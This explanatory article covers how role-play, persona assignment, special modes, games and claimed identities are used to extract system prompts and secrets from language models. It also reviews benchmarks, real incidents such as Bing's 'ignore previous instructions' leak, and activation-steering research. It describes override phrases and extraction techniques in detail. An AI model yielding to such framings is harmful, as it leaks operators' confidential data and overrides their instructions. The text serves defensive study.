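# Role-play and persona framing in attempts to extract protected information from language models

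## Personas, secrets and the order of authority in a deployed model

Role-play and persona framing are ways to get a language model to disclose information that its operator wants kept private. A company that builds a chatbot on a language model usually writes instructions that define the model's persona and what it may do. These instructions often include things that customers should not see, such as internal rules, a discount limit or even a password. A user can ask for this information directly, ask the model to play a careless employee or a character in a story, or claim to be someone with a right to know. Whether these attempts succeed depends on how well the model distinguishes the company's text from the user's, and on how much weight it gives to each.

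### What the model receives

A chat window shows separate turns, but the model receives the whole conversation as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules for formatting this sequence, called a chat template. The template puts a special marker and then a word naming the source before each message, and a closing marker after it. Only the template can produce these markers. If a user types the same characters, the software breaks them into ordinary text tokens.

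The message role is the word that names a message's source. It is usually "system", "user", "assistant" for the model's own earlier replies, or "tool" for material such as search results and program output. The markers differ between model families, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents, but the roles they express are much the same.

The system message, or system prompt, is the text that a developer places before the conversation to set the model's task, persona and rules. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists its normal contents as instructions, persona, tool descriptions and behavioural constraints. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document on how its models should behave, "system" messages come from OpenAI itself, and customers building applications write "developer" messages, which serve the same purpose as the system prompt described above.

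Users normally see only their own messages and the replies, and may not know that a system prompt exists. OpenAI points out that a model running inside someone else's application also cannot know whether there is an end user distinct from the developer. If someone types that they wrote the system prompt, the model therefore has almost no way to check the claim apart from the label on the message.

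### Why the secrets sit beside the persona

The persona instruction is the part of the system prompt that sets the model's role and behaviour. One example in OpenAI's document makes the model a maths tutor for a ninth-grade student and tells it to give hints but withhold the solution. Another makes it a customer service assistant for a fictional company, Acme. The assistant may not grant refunds or discounts and should use empathetic language when it refuses them. It must also keep these instructions private, though it may admit that it has no authority over refunds. This short prompt therefore combines a persona, a rule, a secret and an exception to the secret. In the tutor example, these elements are hard to separate because giving away the answer would also be bad tutoring.

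Developers put confidential information in the system prompt because the model needs it for the job. A support bot cannot apply a refund policy it has never received. OpenAI compares the model to a service agent who studies a training manual before starting work, then uses it to answer customers without giving them the manual. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) write that system prompts may contain carefully developed business logic, safety instructions, and private information such as passwords. They add that a company may regard the prompt as intellectual property, and that knowing it helps an attacker with other attacks.

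Protected information is anything in a model's context that the model has instructions not to disclose, which here includes both the manual and a password. Developers have a good reason to put the manual in the prompt, but they rarely have one for including a password, and official security guidance is to keep credentials out.

### Two meanings of "role"

*A Prompt Pattern Catalog to Enhance Prompt Engineering with ChatGPT* (White, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes a technique that gives the model "a persona or role to play". "Role" here means a character, real or invented, whereas in a chat template it means the label for a message's source. OpenAI's tutor example uses both senses, since a message whose role is "developer" begins by telling the model that it is playing the role of a maths tutor.

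The difference between a message role and a character matters because different parties control them. The application sets the message role, and neither the user nor the model chooses it. A character is only content, and anyone who can write to the model can propose one. When a user asks Acme's assistant to become a careless employee, the character may change, but the request is still in a message labelled "user" and has only a user's authority.

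An attacker can also target the label by writing text that the model will mistake for a message from another source. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct such text, separates attacks that change the apparent source of an instruction from those that change the situation, meaning the world or character in which the model is supposed to be acting. Edelman and colleagues make the same distinction. An invented scenario is meant to make the model set aside the order of authority, while a forged source exploits that order by claiming a higher place in it. A user who claims to be the company's auditor doesn't fit neatly into either class, because the message is correctly labeled as the user's but its content claims authority.

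### Prompt injection and jailbreak

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an outsider's instruction instead of the developer's or the user's. The injection is direct when the attacker types it as a user, and indirect when the attacker plants it in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The injected task can be harmless. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model told to summarise a book and a user who gets it to write a recipe for red-berry cheesecake. The injection succeeds because the model does the user's task and drops the developer's.

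A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce content that its safety training taught it to refuse, such as hate speech or instructions for violence. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish the two terms by saying that "jailbreak" describes a goal and a target, while "prompt injection" describes a method. If a user sends a role-play request for forbidden content to a model with no system prompt, that is a jailbreak but not a prompt injection, because there was no trusted instruction to override. A user who talks Acme's assistant out of its persona and then has it write hate speech has done both.

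Zoppi Serpa and colleagues treat jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection, while Damianakis and Psounis hold that neither is a subset of the other. The second view fits the bare-model case better.

Damianakis and Psounis classify extracting a confidential system prompt as an injection that breaks only the application's rules. The secret may be a discount code whose release would harm nobody outside the company, so a model's record of refusing dangerous requests is weak evidence that it will keep the code secret. The distinction is less clear for some models. OpenAI places the rule against revealing privileged information among those that no developer or user can override, and trains its models to follow the document that contains it. Extracting a secret from such a model therefore goes against both its training and the developer's rules. But this training concerns who may learn the information,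 which can itself be harmless.

### An order of authority that models have to learn

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI attributed prompt injections, jailbreaks and prompt extraction to the lack of an order of authority among a model's instructions. They compared a language model to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, with full privileges, no matter who wrote it. They proposed an instruction hierarchy in which system instructions outrank user messages, and user messages outrank text that the model retrieves.

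Later papers have refined this order of authority. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) writes it as sys ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool, where "history" is the earlier conversation and ≻ means "outranks". *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, from highest authority to lowest: the platform's governing rules (L₀), the developer's system prompt (L₁), settings for the individual user (L₂), the user's message (L₃), and data or tool outputs (L₄). If instructions from two levels conflict, the model must follow the one with higher authority. If they are compatible, it must follow both.

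Most of the difficulty lies in deciding whether a request is compatible with higher-ranking instructions. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a bot instructed to sell cars. If a customer asks it to speak Spanish, the request is aligned with the developer's purpose, and the bot should comply. If a customer declares that the bot is now a gardening helper, the request is misaligned, and the bot should ignore it or, if it can't, refuse. The hierarchy still allows personas. Under OpenAI's document, a user may ask for a realistic pirate, and this overrides the default against swearing. However, a lower-ranking message may not use a different persona to change how the model applies higher-ranking instructions, such as an instruction to keep a refund manual confidential.

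To apply the rule, the model also has to work out what counts as an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* gives the example of a system prompt that forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, followed by a user's message and an email. The same email can be either information or an implied order to share the details, depending on what came before it.

This order of authority describes how the model is intended to behave. In an operating system, the kernel blocks a forbidden call regardless of how the program makes it. A language model processes high-ranking and low-ranking text through the same computation, and training has strengthened its tendency to favor the high-ranking text. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues therefore call the hierarchy a training objective and "not an architectural guarantee".

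The special markers bring the design close to a guarantee but do not provide one. According to Edelman and colleagues, a model could always identify the source of a message by looking back to the last genuine marker and reading the word after it. A two-layer network could do this, but ordinary training does not force a model to adopt the method. In normal conversations, short requests tend to come from users and blocks of structured data from tools, so a model that guesses the source from style is nearly always right, and training has almost no errors to correct. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, report that models do judge the source of a text by how it sounds. Even a model that reads every label correctly must still give the developer priority.

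Stating the order of authority in the prompt is not enough to make a model follow it. *IHEval* (2025) added a paragraph explaining which sources outrank which and found no noticeable improvement in GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, both now old models. Developers therefore try to train models to follow the order. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), for instance, rewards a model for reasoning about which instructions outrank which before it answers.

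OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the company's chain of command as a target and states that production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec. Training cannot cover every situation in real use, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently when circumstances change.

### How a secret-guarding test works

Researchers test how well a model protects a secret by putting one in its system prompt, ordering the model to protect it, and having someone try to obtain it. An early example is Lakera's Gandalf, a game in which players coax a password out of a model. Tensor Trust turned a similar game into an online benchmark. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues audited 363 models, and they report that earlier studies of this type covered between two and ten each.

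In their version, the secret is a random string of 16 letters and digits. The model has orders not to reveal it in prose, verse, translation, riddles or games, and not to confirm or deny guesses. The attacker writes as an ordinary user, with no access to the model's internals, and is adaptive, meaning that it sees each refusal and changes the next attempt in response. In this audit, an AI agent played the attacker while a human researcher steered it. Software between the agent and the target blanked out the secret in every reply, so the agent learned when it had succeeded but never saw the string and could not carry it into another conversation.

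The criterion of success is an exact match. If the attacker sends n messages to a model M that guards the secret f, and receives the replies r₁ to rₙ, then

cap(M) = 1 if f appears verbatim in at least one rₖ, and cap(M) = 0 otherwise.

The test doesn't require anyone to judge whether a refusal was sincere or a hint too broad. The secret is also practically impossible to guess by chance, because 62 possible characters in 16 positions make about 5 × 10²⁸ strings. However, the test is so strict that it misses partial, encoded and paraphrased disclosures, so a model that spells the secret backwards is scored as having kept it.

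If the string appears, the model ranked a user's request above an explicit system instruction at least once. A persistent attacker can often make this happen even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. Suppose that each attempt has a 2% chance of success and that attempts are independent. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one disclosure is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. One disclosure is enough to expose a password that a developer has put in the prompt. The disclosure rate matters more to a developer guarding a slightly embarrassing style guide, but cap(M) does not measure it.

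The result also does not carry over to every kind of secret. A random string has no meaning by itself, but Zoppi Serpa and colleagues note that the same 16 characters pose a different risk once the system prompt calls them an API key (a credential for a paid service) or patient records, and that the model may then guard them more closely. Their audit did not test this. They also decline to generalize from one model to another, even within a family. A model that discloses nothing has withstood only the techniques this attacker tried, and another attacker might succeed. There is some reason to think that such games measure more than skill at the game, because Zoppi Serpa and colleagues report that attacks players devised in Tensor Trust also worked on real applications.

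A disclosure that follows a role-play request is not enough to show that the role-play caused it. In Wallace and colleagues' illustration of prompt extraction, the user assigns no persona and asks the model to repeat its instructions, and the model does so. To show that a persona caused a disclosure, an experimenter has to make the same request to the same model without the persona and compare the results.

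## The forms the framing takes

Suppose a travel company puts an assistant on its website. The system prompt makes it a cheerful travel adviser and lists the current public offers. The prompt also contains a staff code for 30% off any booking, so that the assistant can recognise the code when an employee types it in. Another instruction is never to reveal the code. A user asks for the code and the assistant declines. The user then tells it to answer as an employee who is bored with the job and doesn't care about company rules, and asks this employee for the code.

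The new message asks the model to reply as a clerk instead of as the company's adviser. The adviser is discreet, while the clerk, by the user's description, ignores company policy. This changes what counts as a good answer. A good reply from the adviser would politely decline the user's question and point to the public offers, but the same reply would be out of character for the clerk.

The role-play framing doesn't change the company's instructions. The system prompt still forbids disclosure, the message still has only a user's authority, and the user still wants the code. Although the clerk is invented, anyone who reads the real code in his lines can use it to book a holiday. A model could play the clerk and have him grumble about head office without giving the code, or have him give a made-up one. Either response would satisfy both the user's wish for a performance and the company's instruction.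 The framing succeeds only when the character's indifference to the rules carries over to how the model handles the real code. Role adherence, the tendency of a model to keep its output consistent with the character it is playing, is one explanation for this.

### Parts a user can give the model

The bored clerk is an assigned persona, meaning a character, job or mode that the user gives to the model. PIAtlas, a detailed classification of such framings by Damianakis and Psounis, sorts prompt injections by how the attacker words them rather than by what the attacker wants. It lists jobs and personality traits as separate kinds of persona, and the bored clerk has one of each. The clerk works for the same company as the adviser and would plausibly know the code, so the user has to change only his attitude.

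A fictional character can be further from the company's setting. The user might ask the model to play a villain who enjoys betraying employers, or might leave its persona unchanged and ask it to write a short scene in which a travel agent whispers the code to a friend. Damianakis and Psounis classify the first as a persona and the second as fiction, which includes stories whose text must contain the information the attacker wants. Such a story needs only a plot that is incomplete without the code, so its narrator doesn't have to break any rules.

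People were trying both approaches within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people between December 2022 and January 2023 who deliberately provoked language models into breaking their rules, some professionally and most for fun. One got instructions for raising the dead by asking for a poem. Another recalled a security check in which the prompt set up a named person who monitored incoming messages. The attacker continued the narrative by writing that this person had died of a heart attack. The example is relevant to persona instructions because the guard was itself a character, so the attacker could change what happened to it by continuing the story.

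A split persona divides the model into one character that follows the rules and one that doesn't, and the user asks for an answer from each. The travel assistant would first decline as the adviser and then reply as an unfiltered twin. A refusal no longer ends the exchange, because it is only one of the two answers the format requires. The interviewees knew DAN ("Do Anything Now"), the best-known unrestricted persona, as a ready-made template that people shared online. Some versions had the model give the two answers side by side.

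Other users ask the model to play a machine instead of a person. The user tells the travel assistant that it is now the console of the booking system and asks it to print the stored settings. A console is expected to print them accurately, without tact or loyalty to the company. Inie and colleagues interviewed one person who worked with an imaginary computer of this kind. If it reported that a website did not exist, the interviewee told it to imagine that the site was working, and carried on.

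An attacker who claims a special mode has to invent even less. The user tells the assistant that it has entered a maintenance or training mode in which the usual restrictions are off. One interviewee described telling a model that it was in a "special training mode" of this kind. Damianakis and Psounis count a special mode as a persona and a simulated computer as a simulation, but they apply the same test to both. The words must change the model's own identity, mode or environment, whether the attacker presents the change as pretence or as fact.

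Asserted facts of this sort have appeared in real attacks. Damianakis and Psounis analysed thirteen publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026 and found scenario framing in two. In October 2024 the security company HiddenLayer hijacked Anthropic's computer-using agent with a document that claimed, among other things, that the agent was in a sandbox for security testing. In April 2026 researchers published an attack that stole credentials from coding agents, and part of its text claimed that the environment was safe. Neither attack involved a character. Attackers may find it more useful to give an automated agent false information about its surroundings than to give it a character to play.

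In a game, the user sets rules under which the assistant wins by disclosing the secret. The assistant might have to answer questions about the code until the user works it out, losing a point for each evasion. Games are well suited to extracting secrets because they allow disclosure in pieces that each look harmless. The company's instruction may not cover confirming that the code starts with a T, for example. This is presumably why the instructions in the secret-guarding audit by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues explicitly prohibited playing games and confirming guesses.

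In the last variant, the user gives the model itself the authority to release the information. The user tells the travel assistant that it is the head of sales, who decides which customers may have the staff code, and then asks for a decision. PIAtlas has no separate entry for this and would treat it as a job persona. The careless clerk has to ignore the company's instruction, but the head of sales can treat it as already satisfied because, by the user's account, the rule is hers to apply. A model that would reject open rule-breaking might still accept this reasoning, even though the head of sales's authority comes only from the user's message.

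### When the user takes the part

In a claimed identity, the user doesn't give the assistant a new role but makes a claim about himself. He might say that he is the company's regional manager, locked out of the staff portal and in need of the code. The assistant is still the adviser, with the same manners and rules, but the user's claim appears to give it a reason to make an exception.

A user who claims to be a manager may be telling the truth, and refusing an honest manager would do the company some harm. A login check would settle the claim. A persona assigned to the model, such as a bored clerk, has nothing to verify because neither party believes it is real. Damianakis and Psounis therefore match claims about the user with verification of authority outside the prompt, and assigned personas with either limits on personas or training that keeps the model's behaviour constant across invented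 situations.

A well-known early case of claimed identity involved Microsoft's Bing Chat. In February 2023, days after its launch, Ars Technica reported that Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, had obtained its initial instructions, which included an internal codename, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing it. Liu used no role-play. He told the model to ignore its previous instructions and asked what was at the beginning of the document. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, obtained the instructions by posing as a developer at OpenAI. Since Liu's plain request had worked, von Hagen may not have needed the claimed identity, and the case doesn't establish whether it helped.

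*Cracking Aegis* (Fu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a game that uses impersonation to teach people about privacy. The player investigates an abandoned laboratory occupied only by Aegis, a language model with the persona of a proud and dismissive guard. To progress, the player has to convince Aegis that they are the laboratory's missing chief scientist, Dr Evelyn Smith, and answer its security questions. In six further scenes, the player tries to extract passwords, surveillance logs and private messages.

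Twenty-two people took part in the study. They told Aegis stories and built emotional rapport with it to support the false identity. They presented these stories as true, unlike the whispered scene at the travel agency. Afterwards, several connected what they had done with phishing and impersonation outside the game. The study gives evidence of what people do once they have an identity to defend, but it can't show that they would have chosen impersonation over other approaches, since the rules required it. It also doesn't measure how well a company's assistant would resist persuasion, because Fu and colleagues designed Aegis to resist simple questions and yield to a persuasive player. They did this because players who never got past it would learn little.

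### The boundary, and how attackers cross it

People who attack models do not necessarily distinguish between playing a role themselves and giving the model one. Inie and colleagues derived their categories from interviews, and their role-playing category includes claims of authority as well as DAN and other personas. One interviewee wrote to the model as a professor setting an assignment because he expected more accurate answers that way, so his example of claimed authority was not an attack.

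PIAtlas distinguishes a persona given to the model from a role claimed by a human. Damianakis and Psounis begin with a fixed request and ask which other parts of the text an attacker could change to make a model comply. They identify six parts and define one class of attack for each. Scenario framing changes the situation in which the model judges the request. Social engineering changes the reason to comply, by making a claim in ordinary prose about the speaker or the real world. A persona that the user gives to the model is therefore scenario framing, and a human who claims a role is doing social engineering. The second class includes a user who says he is the company's auditor, since he neither forges a message label nor invents a world.

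The rules separate statements that sound much alike. Applied to the travel company, they give these pairs:

| Social engineering | Scenario framing |
|---|---|
| The user is the company's auditor. | The assistant is the company's auditor. |
| The conversation is part of an authorised security test. | The assistant is in a sandbox, where nothing it writes has any effect. |
| The company made the staff code public this morning. | The conversation takes place in a world where companies publish their staff codes. |
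| The assistant is braver than its competitors. | The assistant is now a reckless person. |

Damianakis and Psounis classify merely declaring the confidentiality rule void as instruction manipulation, which covers changes to the command itself. It becomes scenario framing only when the user names a mode, identity or environment in which the rule lapses. They concede that one could sensibly merge scenario framing with social engineering, but this would lose the distinction between describing a situation and giving a reason. That distinction seems worth keeping for protecting secrets, if only because the company can check one kind of statement and not the other.

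The classes apply to stretches of text rather than whole messages, so one message can belong to both. For example, the user might tell the travel assistant that he trains new staff, and ask it to play a careless employee so that his trainees can see what not to do. The claim about his job makes the role-play seem respectable, and without it the model has little reason to play someone careless with company secrets. The persona is also needed, because a careless employee will say the code aloud, while the model would otherwise answer the trainer as a discreet adviser.

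The "grandma" framing, which spread online in spring 2023, combines scenario framing with social engineering. The user asks the model to play a deceased grandmother who used to tell bedtime stories about her time at a napalm factory, and often adds how much they miss her. The grandmother and her stories are the scenario, and the appeal to grief is the social engineering. Inie and colleagues classify the framing as distraction, rather than role-play or fiction, because they think the unrelated context helps the request get past a filter. All three descriptions fit the text, but none establishes which element made the prompt effective. The original version sought dangerous knowledge that the model had from training, so it was a jailbreak and did not extract a secret from a system prompt.

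The same combination of persona and pretext appeared in a far more serious case. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attackers, whom it identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its Claude model to carry out much of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. They had told the model that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm (the persona) and was doing defensive testing (the pretext). The attackers wanted the model to break into other people's systems to get data held there, not to reveal anything in its own context. The case shows that serious attackers use this framing, but it is not evidence about whether the framing gets a discount code out of a chatbot.

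### What the collections contain

Evidence on how common these framings are comes from Damianakis and Psounis, who merged twenty public datasets into a corpus of 444,498 attack instructions and labelled 8,663 of them. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each of these records separately, assigned every technique it found from a list of 34, and quoted the words that justified each label. If a record wrapped a particular request in reusable text, a placeholder replaced the request so that the labels would reflect how the attacker built the text, not what it was for.

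The first author then labelled 300 records without seeing the model's labels or the records' origins. He and the model agreed in 99% of cases on whether a record contained scenario framing. In only one record did one of them label the framing a real-world pretext and the other a fictional frame. The check is limited because it used a single human annotator, who had also helped to write the rules, but the labels look sound enough for counting.

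Scenario framing appears in 13.6% of the 4,663 templates from curated benchmarks and in 4.3% of 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people wrote emails to subvert a simulated email assistant and revised them against its defences. Social engineering is much more common, appearing in 29.5% of the curated templates and 66.6% of those from LLMail-Inject. About three quarters of the curated templates with scenario framing (482) also contain social engineering.

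These figures depend heavily on which benchmarks are included. About half of the 1,079 templates from BrowseSafe, a benchmark of instructions planted in web pages for AI browsers, use scenario framing, and they make up some 550 of the roughly 634 cases in the curated set. Without BrowseSafe, the curated share would drop to between 2% and 3%, which is below the competition's. ASB, a benchmark for tool-using agents, supplies 2,000 templates made by combining five wrappers with 400 tool names, and none has scenario framing. Without ASB, the share would rise to about 24%. Damianakis and Psounis report the fall from 14% to 4% between benchmark designers and adaptive attackers as part of a wider contrast, but for this class the apparent fall depends on BrowseSafe alone. Most of the overlap with social engineering also comes from BrowseSafe.

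Even a stable percentage would measure how often people or programs wrote a certain kind of text, not how well it worked, and a designer can easily double it by generating more variants. A framing that appears in 4% of attempts and succeeds half the time produces more successes than one that appears in 70% and succeeds once in a hundred. Damianakis and Psounis make the same point about their own counts. The competition's class counts don't show which framings work either, even though contestants who can see the results tend to drop what fails. Only 1.4% of distinct submissions achieved their objective, and the counts do not separate these from the rest. The contestants were also writing emails for an assistant to process, a format poorly suited to proposing a role-play.

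AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDyn, four benchmarks that researchers commonly use to evaluate defences for agents, contain no scenario-framed templates. A defence can therefore score perfectly on all four without being tested against a persona, a special mode or a story. CyberSecEval, another benchmark in the curated set, has 154 templates and comes closer to the travel company's problem. One of its attackers claims to be the boss and asks for a password, and another moves the conversation to a planet where sharing personal data is normal. Scenario framing appears in 26% of its templates and social engineering in 27%.

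Damianakis and Psounis did not label the most relevant part of the corpus, nearly 270,000 instructions from Lakera's Gandalf and Mosscap games and a 2024 capture-the-flag contest. In these competitions, players try to get a secret out of a model. Without labels for these instructions, the counts don't show how often players assign the model a role and how often they take one themselves.

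## Role adherence as an explanation

Counts of attack texts don't explain why a model playing a bored clerk would give away a code that the same model keeps secret when playing the company's adviser. One explanation starts with how a language model produces text. The model takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. After pretraining, the first stage of training, these probabilities follow the patterns of the large body of human writing the model learned from. If the sequence is half a conversation with a rude shopkeeper, the likely continuation is more rudeness.

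*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains chatbot behavior as role-play. A developer can turn a pretrained model into a chatbot by prefacing the conversation with a description of the chatbot's character and some sample dialogue. The model then continues the text as someone who fits the description might. Because the description is short and the conversation keeps adding to it or overwriting it, a user can lead the chatbot, on purpose or by accident, into a role its designers never intended. The novels, screenplays and interviews in the training text contain many other roles.

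Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improvising performer rather than an actor who has studied one part. They illustrate this with twenty questions. A model that agrees to think of an object doesn't settle on one. When the player gives up, it names something that fits its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. In their view, characters work the same way. Many are consistent with the text at any point, and each new line makes some of them less likely.

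Their paper covers only models straight from pretraining, which companies rarely offer to customers. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to finished assistants. In their account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) offers some support. In its experiments, training a model only on third-person stories about human characters gave the model's Assistant traits from those stories. The stories contained no direct evidence about the Assistant's character, so the model seems to represent the Assistant partly with the mechanisms it uses for fictional people.

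If this is right, training has made the Assistant by far the most likely character in ordinary conversations without removing the others. A user who describes a clerk bored with company policy gives the model evidence that the clerk will speak next instead of the Assistant. Role adherence would then favour disclosure, because a clerk who has stopped caring about the rules would probably read out the code.

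### A sum over characters

A short formula makes the account more precise. Let x be everything in the model's context and c a character. Let w(c | x) be the weight that the context gives this character, and d(c, x) the chance that this character discloses the secret. Then

P(disclosure | x) = Σ w(c | x) · d(c, x),

where the sum runs over all characters and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two characters, the discreet adviser, who discloses the code 1% of the time, and the careless clerk, who discloses it 60% of the time. These numbers are invented for illustration. In an ordinary conversation, the adviser might have a weight of 0.95 and the clerk 0.05, so the chance of disclosure is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.0395, or about 4%. The clerk accounts for about three quarters of that. If a role-play request makes the weights equal, the chance rises to 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.6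 = 0.305, or about 30%, even though each character's own disclosure rate is unchanged.

The formula also shows how to permit role-play safely. If training reduced the clerk's own chance of disclosing from 60% to 2%, equal weights would give an overall chance of only 1.5%, so the model could play the grumbling clerk with little risk of revealing the company's code.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give this idea a firmer mathematical basis. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, in which a prompt changes the balance according to Bayes' rule. In the travel company example, the new odds on the clerk are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the user's message in the clerk's kind of text divided by its probability in the adviser's. The odds start at 1 to 19, so a message 19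 times as probable under the clerk makes them even.

Wolf and colleagues prove that if the ill-behaved component has any weight, some prompt exists that brings the model's behaviour as close to that component's as one likes. The proof assumes that the two components stay distinguishable however long the text grows. Each sentence typical of the ill-behaved component then raises the logarithm of the odds by at least some amount β on average. Going from 1:19 to even odds takes a rise of ln 19, about 2.9, which is roughly six sentences if β is 0.5. A protective system prompt lowers the odds, but under a further assumption, Wolf and colleagues prove that it lowers them only by a finite amount, which a longer attack can make up.

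The theorem guarantees that a harmful prompt exists, but it doesn't show that a request to play a clerk is one. Wolf and colleagues regard the malicious personas in early ChatGPT jailbreaks as a large-scale demonstration of their result. However, the components in their proof are distributions over plain text with no message roles, and neither the theorem nor the formula accounts for the instruction hierarchy.

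The formula has other gaps. It fixes the weights for a whole reply, but a model writes one token at a time and could begin as the adviser and finish as the clerk. It also treats adviser and clerk as alternatives, when the model might be better described as an adviser imitating a clerk. *R²A* (2026), which is about how models learn to use personas, writes behaviour in nearly the same form, with one factor for selecting a persona and another for acting it, but notes that the model need not contain separate modules for the two.

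A more serious problem is that the formula can fit any result. Anyone who observes a 30% disclosure rate can find weights and chances that produce 30%. The formula explains that rate only if researchers can identify the characters without relying on it. Researchers have tried to do this by examining what happens inside models.

### Measuring distance from the Assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 characters, including a consultant, a gamer, a ghost and a hive. They asked every character the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per character. Another model judged which answers really expressed the character. For those answers, Lu and colleagues averaged the model's activations, the lists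 of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The average represented each character as a point in a space of activations.

They next computed the direction along which these points differed most. The characters fell in much the same order along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Ghosts and bards were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. When the models answered without an assigned character, their activations lay almost at the consultant end. Along the next nine directions, they lay well inside the characters' range.

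Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for default answers minus the average for fully played characters. This direction is informative because it is close to the main direction of variation among the characters, which they had already found without using the default answers. The subtraction alone would produce some direction in any model. The axis also seems to predate assistant training. The pretrained version of Gemma arranged the characters along nearly identical directions, and when Lu and colleagues pushed two pretrained models toward the assistant end, the models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. One would expect this if later training refined a type of character that the model already had.

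Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behaviour by adding multiples of it to the models' activations during text generation, a technique called steering. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt a character fully. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked for its name, it normally gave its own. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

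Lu and colleagues also tried 1,100 combinations of a persona and a harmful question, covering 44 kinds of harm. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of them, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given the questions alone. Steering toward the Assistant reduced the rate considerably, and steering away raised it slightly. The researchers then tested limiting the activations as a defence.

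Position on the axis therefore behaves somewhat like the Assistant's weight in the formula, but it doesn't determine the outcome. In another experiment, the model answered a harmless question in character and then received a harmful one. The further the first answer lay from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Both factors in the formula seem to matter: how far the model has moved from the Assistant and which character it has moved to.

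These experiments concern harmful content, most of it general knowledge from training, so they provide only indirect evidence about secrets. Lu and colleagues also placed the personas in the system prompt, where they had a developer's authority. A customer who proposes the same persona in a chat has less authority, so the 65% to 88% figures are a poor guide to that customer's chances of success. The experiments used open models from 2024 and 2025 because this kind of research requires access to activations.

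The Assistant may not be a single character even within one model. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, while two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969. Steering still worked on a translated role-play jailbreak. Across nine languages, the rate of clearly harmful help fell from 51% to 23% when they steered toward the Assistant and rose to 58% when they steered away.

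In languages with little text on the web, the model's default state was nearer the role-playing end. Yoo and colleagues suggest that a smaller push would be enough to put the model fully into character in these languages. But in their data, Qwen fully adopted the assigned character in only 38% of answers in those languages, compared with 82% in languages with plenty of text.

### What survives in the character

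A model could move far from the Assistant persona without abandoning it. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, examined this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of features, many of which a person can interpret. They studied Gemma 3 4B and checked their main findings on Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma wrote 42,500 short passages in three settings. In the first, it answered emotional messages as its default self. In the second, it answered them as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy. In the third, it wrote stories about characters with strong emotions.

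The assigned personas had much more in common with the Assistant than the story characters did. At the middle of the three layers examined, 44 of the selected features were present in both the default and role-play settings, but only 7 in both the default and story settings. Danilov and colleagues also identified features that produce typical Assistant behaviour, such as offering help or reassurance. On average, these features were active in 82% of default samples and 57% of role-play samples, but in at most 2.2% of story samples. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every persona, including the dog.

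Role-play added features to this core. Some supplied a persona's vocabulary and manner, while others belonged to what Danilov and colleagues call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model writes from inside a character. One such feature was active in 4.3% of default samples, 45% of samples for the teacher, whose manner is closest to the Assistant's, and at least 97.5% for the janitor, the robot and the dog. When the researchers suppressed this feature and a related one together, the output read like an assistant trying to portray a character.

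The clerk therefore probably contains much of the adviser, although the two are separate alternatives in the formula. The same evidence might suggest that asking for a story is riskier than assigning a persona, because a story character who reveals the code has less of the Assistant in him. This experiment gives only weak support for that conclusion, since both models are small, the passages were only 50 tokens long, and the personas were harmless figures with nothing to hide. The absence of a reassurance feature also doesn't show that the model has stopped applying the company's rule.

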